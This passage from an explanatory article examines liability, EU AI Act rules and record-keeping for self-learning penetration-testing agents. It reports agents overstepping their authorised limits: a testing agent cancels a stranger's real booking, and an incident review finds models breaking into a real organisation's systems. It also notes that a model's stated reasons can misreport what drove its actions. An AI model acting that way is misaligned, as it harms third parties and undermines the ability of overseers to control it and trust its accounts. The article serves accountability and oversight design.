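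Hanstock says it is also unsettled whether a customer's permission to a testing firm covers actions the agent chose for itself. The position is worse if the firm uses another company's platform and has no right to pass the permission on. Some contracts now state that the authorisation covers autonomous activity, but no court has tested that wording. Even if a court upheld it, it shouldn't be read as permission to leave the scope. At the booking company, it would protect the firm when the agent invents a new way to examine the search page, but not over the cancelled reservation.

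Hanstock suggests the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a model. Under the Act, the person in the driver's seat is immune from certain driving offences while the car drives itself, and the company that put the vehicle on the road is liable. A similar law for testing agents could protect the operator and hold either the testing firm or the vendor liable. Parliament would have to choose between them, which is harder when the agent learns because both may have changed it.

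### What the EU AI Act requires of systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act has specific rules for systems that continue to learn after release, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, which probably don't include penetration testing agents. An AI system can be high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples from that list, which doesn't include security testing.

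An agent would most likely fall on the list under critical infrastructure, which includes safety components of electricity, water and important digital networks. However, recital 55 of the Act says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An agent designed to send employees fake phishing emails and evaluate each person's behaviour might fall under the employment category, which covers monitoring workers. The booking site's agent fits neither category. Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on this classification, and the final version could change how borderline cases are classified.

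The high-risk rules aren't in force yet either. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of those rules would have applied. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as those in Annex III and, according to CMS, from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

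Even so, the rules are a useful model for a contract. They cover five matters that arise on the booking site:

- **Logging (Article 12).** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help identify a risk or a substantial modification.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, which no stop button cures.
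- **Feedback loops (Article 15).** Developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operations. An agent that stores its own unreviewed cancellations as successes, and then cancels more readily, is in such a loop.
- **Substantial modification (Article 3).** This is a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.
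- **Changes planned in advance (Article 43).** A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

Following the last rule, the booking company could compromise between the two wordings of its authorisation by authorising the agent together with a written list of permitted changes. The list might let the agent store lessons about how pages behave and lower its own request rate. The firm could add scripts after a night of tests and the expert's approval. No lesson could widen what the agent may do to a reservation, and any change not on the list would pause the test until the company agreed to it.

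It isn't clear how far this idea extends under the Act itself. A provider can describe in advance the kinds of lesson an agent may store, but not what each lesson will contain, and a regulator might not accept a list of kinds as a predetermined change. In a private contract, the two sides can define the list however they like. Adopting the reservation script would still have been a permitted change under the list above, but the contract would not have authorised the cancellation.

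Responsibility can also pass to another company when the system changes. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. A testing firm would therefore take over responsibility for such an agent's compliance from the original vendor if the lessons it approved changed the agent that much.

### Is anyone to blame for what the agent learned?

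Matthias (2004) argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for the harm they do. On this account, we hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules of behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it. Blaming either of them for what those learned rules produce would therefore be unfair, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or live with harm for which no one is responsible.

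The booking site's agent only partly fits the second step. Nobody at the firm wrote the script or could have foreseen the company's new code in detail. But the firm decided whether the agent could learn at all, tested the script and chose to keep it. It could also have used ordinary software to check who owned each reservation before a cancellation. The argument is stronger when the agent stores hundreds of lessons that no one reads, though the firm chose that arrangement too.

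The usual reply is that a firm that deploys a learning system can't predict each change but knows that changes will come and that some may be bad. It goes ahead because it expects to profit, so it accepts the risk and should pay when things go wrong. The law already treats some risks this way. An employer generally pays for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The stranger with the cancelled booking has a good claim to similar treatment, because they accepted no risk.

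The reply is convincing about compensation but less so about blame. A firm that took every reasonable precaution might still owe the stranger a room, but it would be odd to call the firm culpable. Matthias could say that this is the gap he described, with insurance covering the losses. Payment probably matters more to most owners, but a criminal court or a professional disciplinary body needs a culpable person.

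"Those who deploy it" can also mean several companies. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says that AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute. She also thinks courts can often infer fault without examining the model, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Responsibility is harder to divide when an agent has learned on the job. The car's maker determined how it drives, but the reservation script came from a test that the firm ran on a site that the owner later changed.

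*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) warned that blame tends to settle on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the design of the systems had shaped what the operators could see and do.

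The booking company's expert is in this position. Her name is on the approval of the script, but the log will show less clearly that the firm gave her 20 judgements a day for 200 doubtful decisions, or that the owner released new code without warning. A fair contract would make her answerable for ignoring an alarm or approving something she could see was forbidden. The firm would answer for the number of decisions it gave her, the tests it ran and the controls it left out. The owner should bear part of the loss if the contract required it to announce new code and it didn't. The developer would share the loss if it knew about a fault in the model and hadn't disclosed it.

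### The records a dispute would need

Hanstock's test for any agent is whether the firm can prove on whose behalf, and under what authority, it took a harmful action. That is difficult if one agent starts 20 others that each exist for seconds. To reconstruct the cancellation on day four, an investigator would need:

- the authorisation in force at that moment, with the scope, the permitted changes and the signatures
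- a complete saved version of the agent as it was then
- the history of the script, including the log that prompted it, the test results and the name of whoever approved it
- the action itself, with the time, the identity of the agent or sub-agent, the account it used, the request and the site's reply
- the lessons and other text that the agent had in its prompt when it acted
- any request to the expert, exactly as she saw it, with her answer and the time she took
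- the booking company's own server logs and the time of its code release

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards before they make it, including the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved it. They say this record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. The record could also hurt the company if it shows that someone described the danger accurately and went ahead anyway.

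The agent shouldn't be able to edit these records. One common protection is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, eₜ)

Here eₜ is the new entry, hₜ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is a function that turns them into a short code. If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint and every later one change. The firm can send the latest fingerprint to the owner each evening, so neither side can rewrite that day's log unnoticed.

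This shows that nobody changed an entry afterwards, but not that the entry was true or that the agent recorded everything it did. That is why the server logs matter, though even they may not identify who acted. Hanstock warns that if the agent's credentials are weak, an attacker could pose as the agent and work under cover of the authorised test.

The agent's written reasons are weaker evidence than its actions. A language model can give an explanation that leaves out what influenced its choice, so a note reading "this is a test reservation" doesn't prove that the agent relied on that belief. An approval in the log also doesn't prove that the expert understood the request.

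Running the saved agent again can help, but a language model may act differently each time, so a few runs without a cancellation prove little. Comparing many runs with and without a particular lesson in the agent's memory is more informative. Suppose that on a copy of the site, the agent cancels a stranger's reservation in 30 of 100 runs with the lesson and in 2 of 100 without it. The lesson then probably accounts for most of those cancellations, although no number of repetitions can prove that it caused the one on day four. The copy also has to match the site as it was that afternoon, and the booking company may not have kept such a copy.

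Someone also has to read the records. Anthropic had logs of its earliest incident for about three months before it looked for incidents. It then reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. OpenAI has since introduced a deadline for its most severe alerts, and the people on duty are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The booking contract could set a similar deadline and name the person at the firm who must meet it, including at night, when the agent is still running while the expert sleeps.
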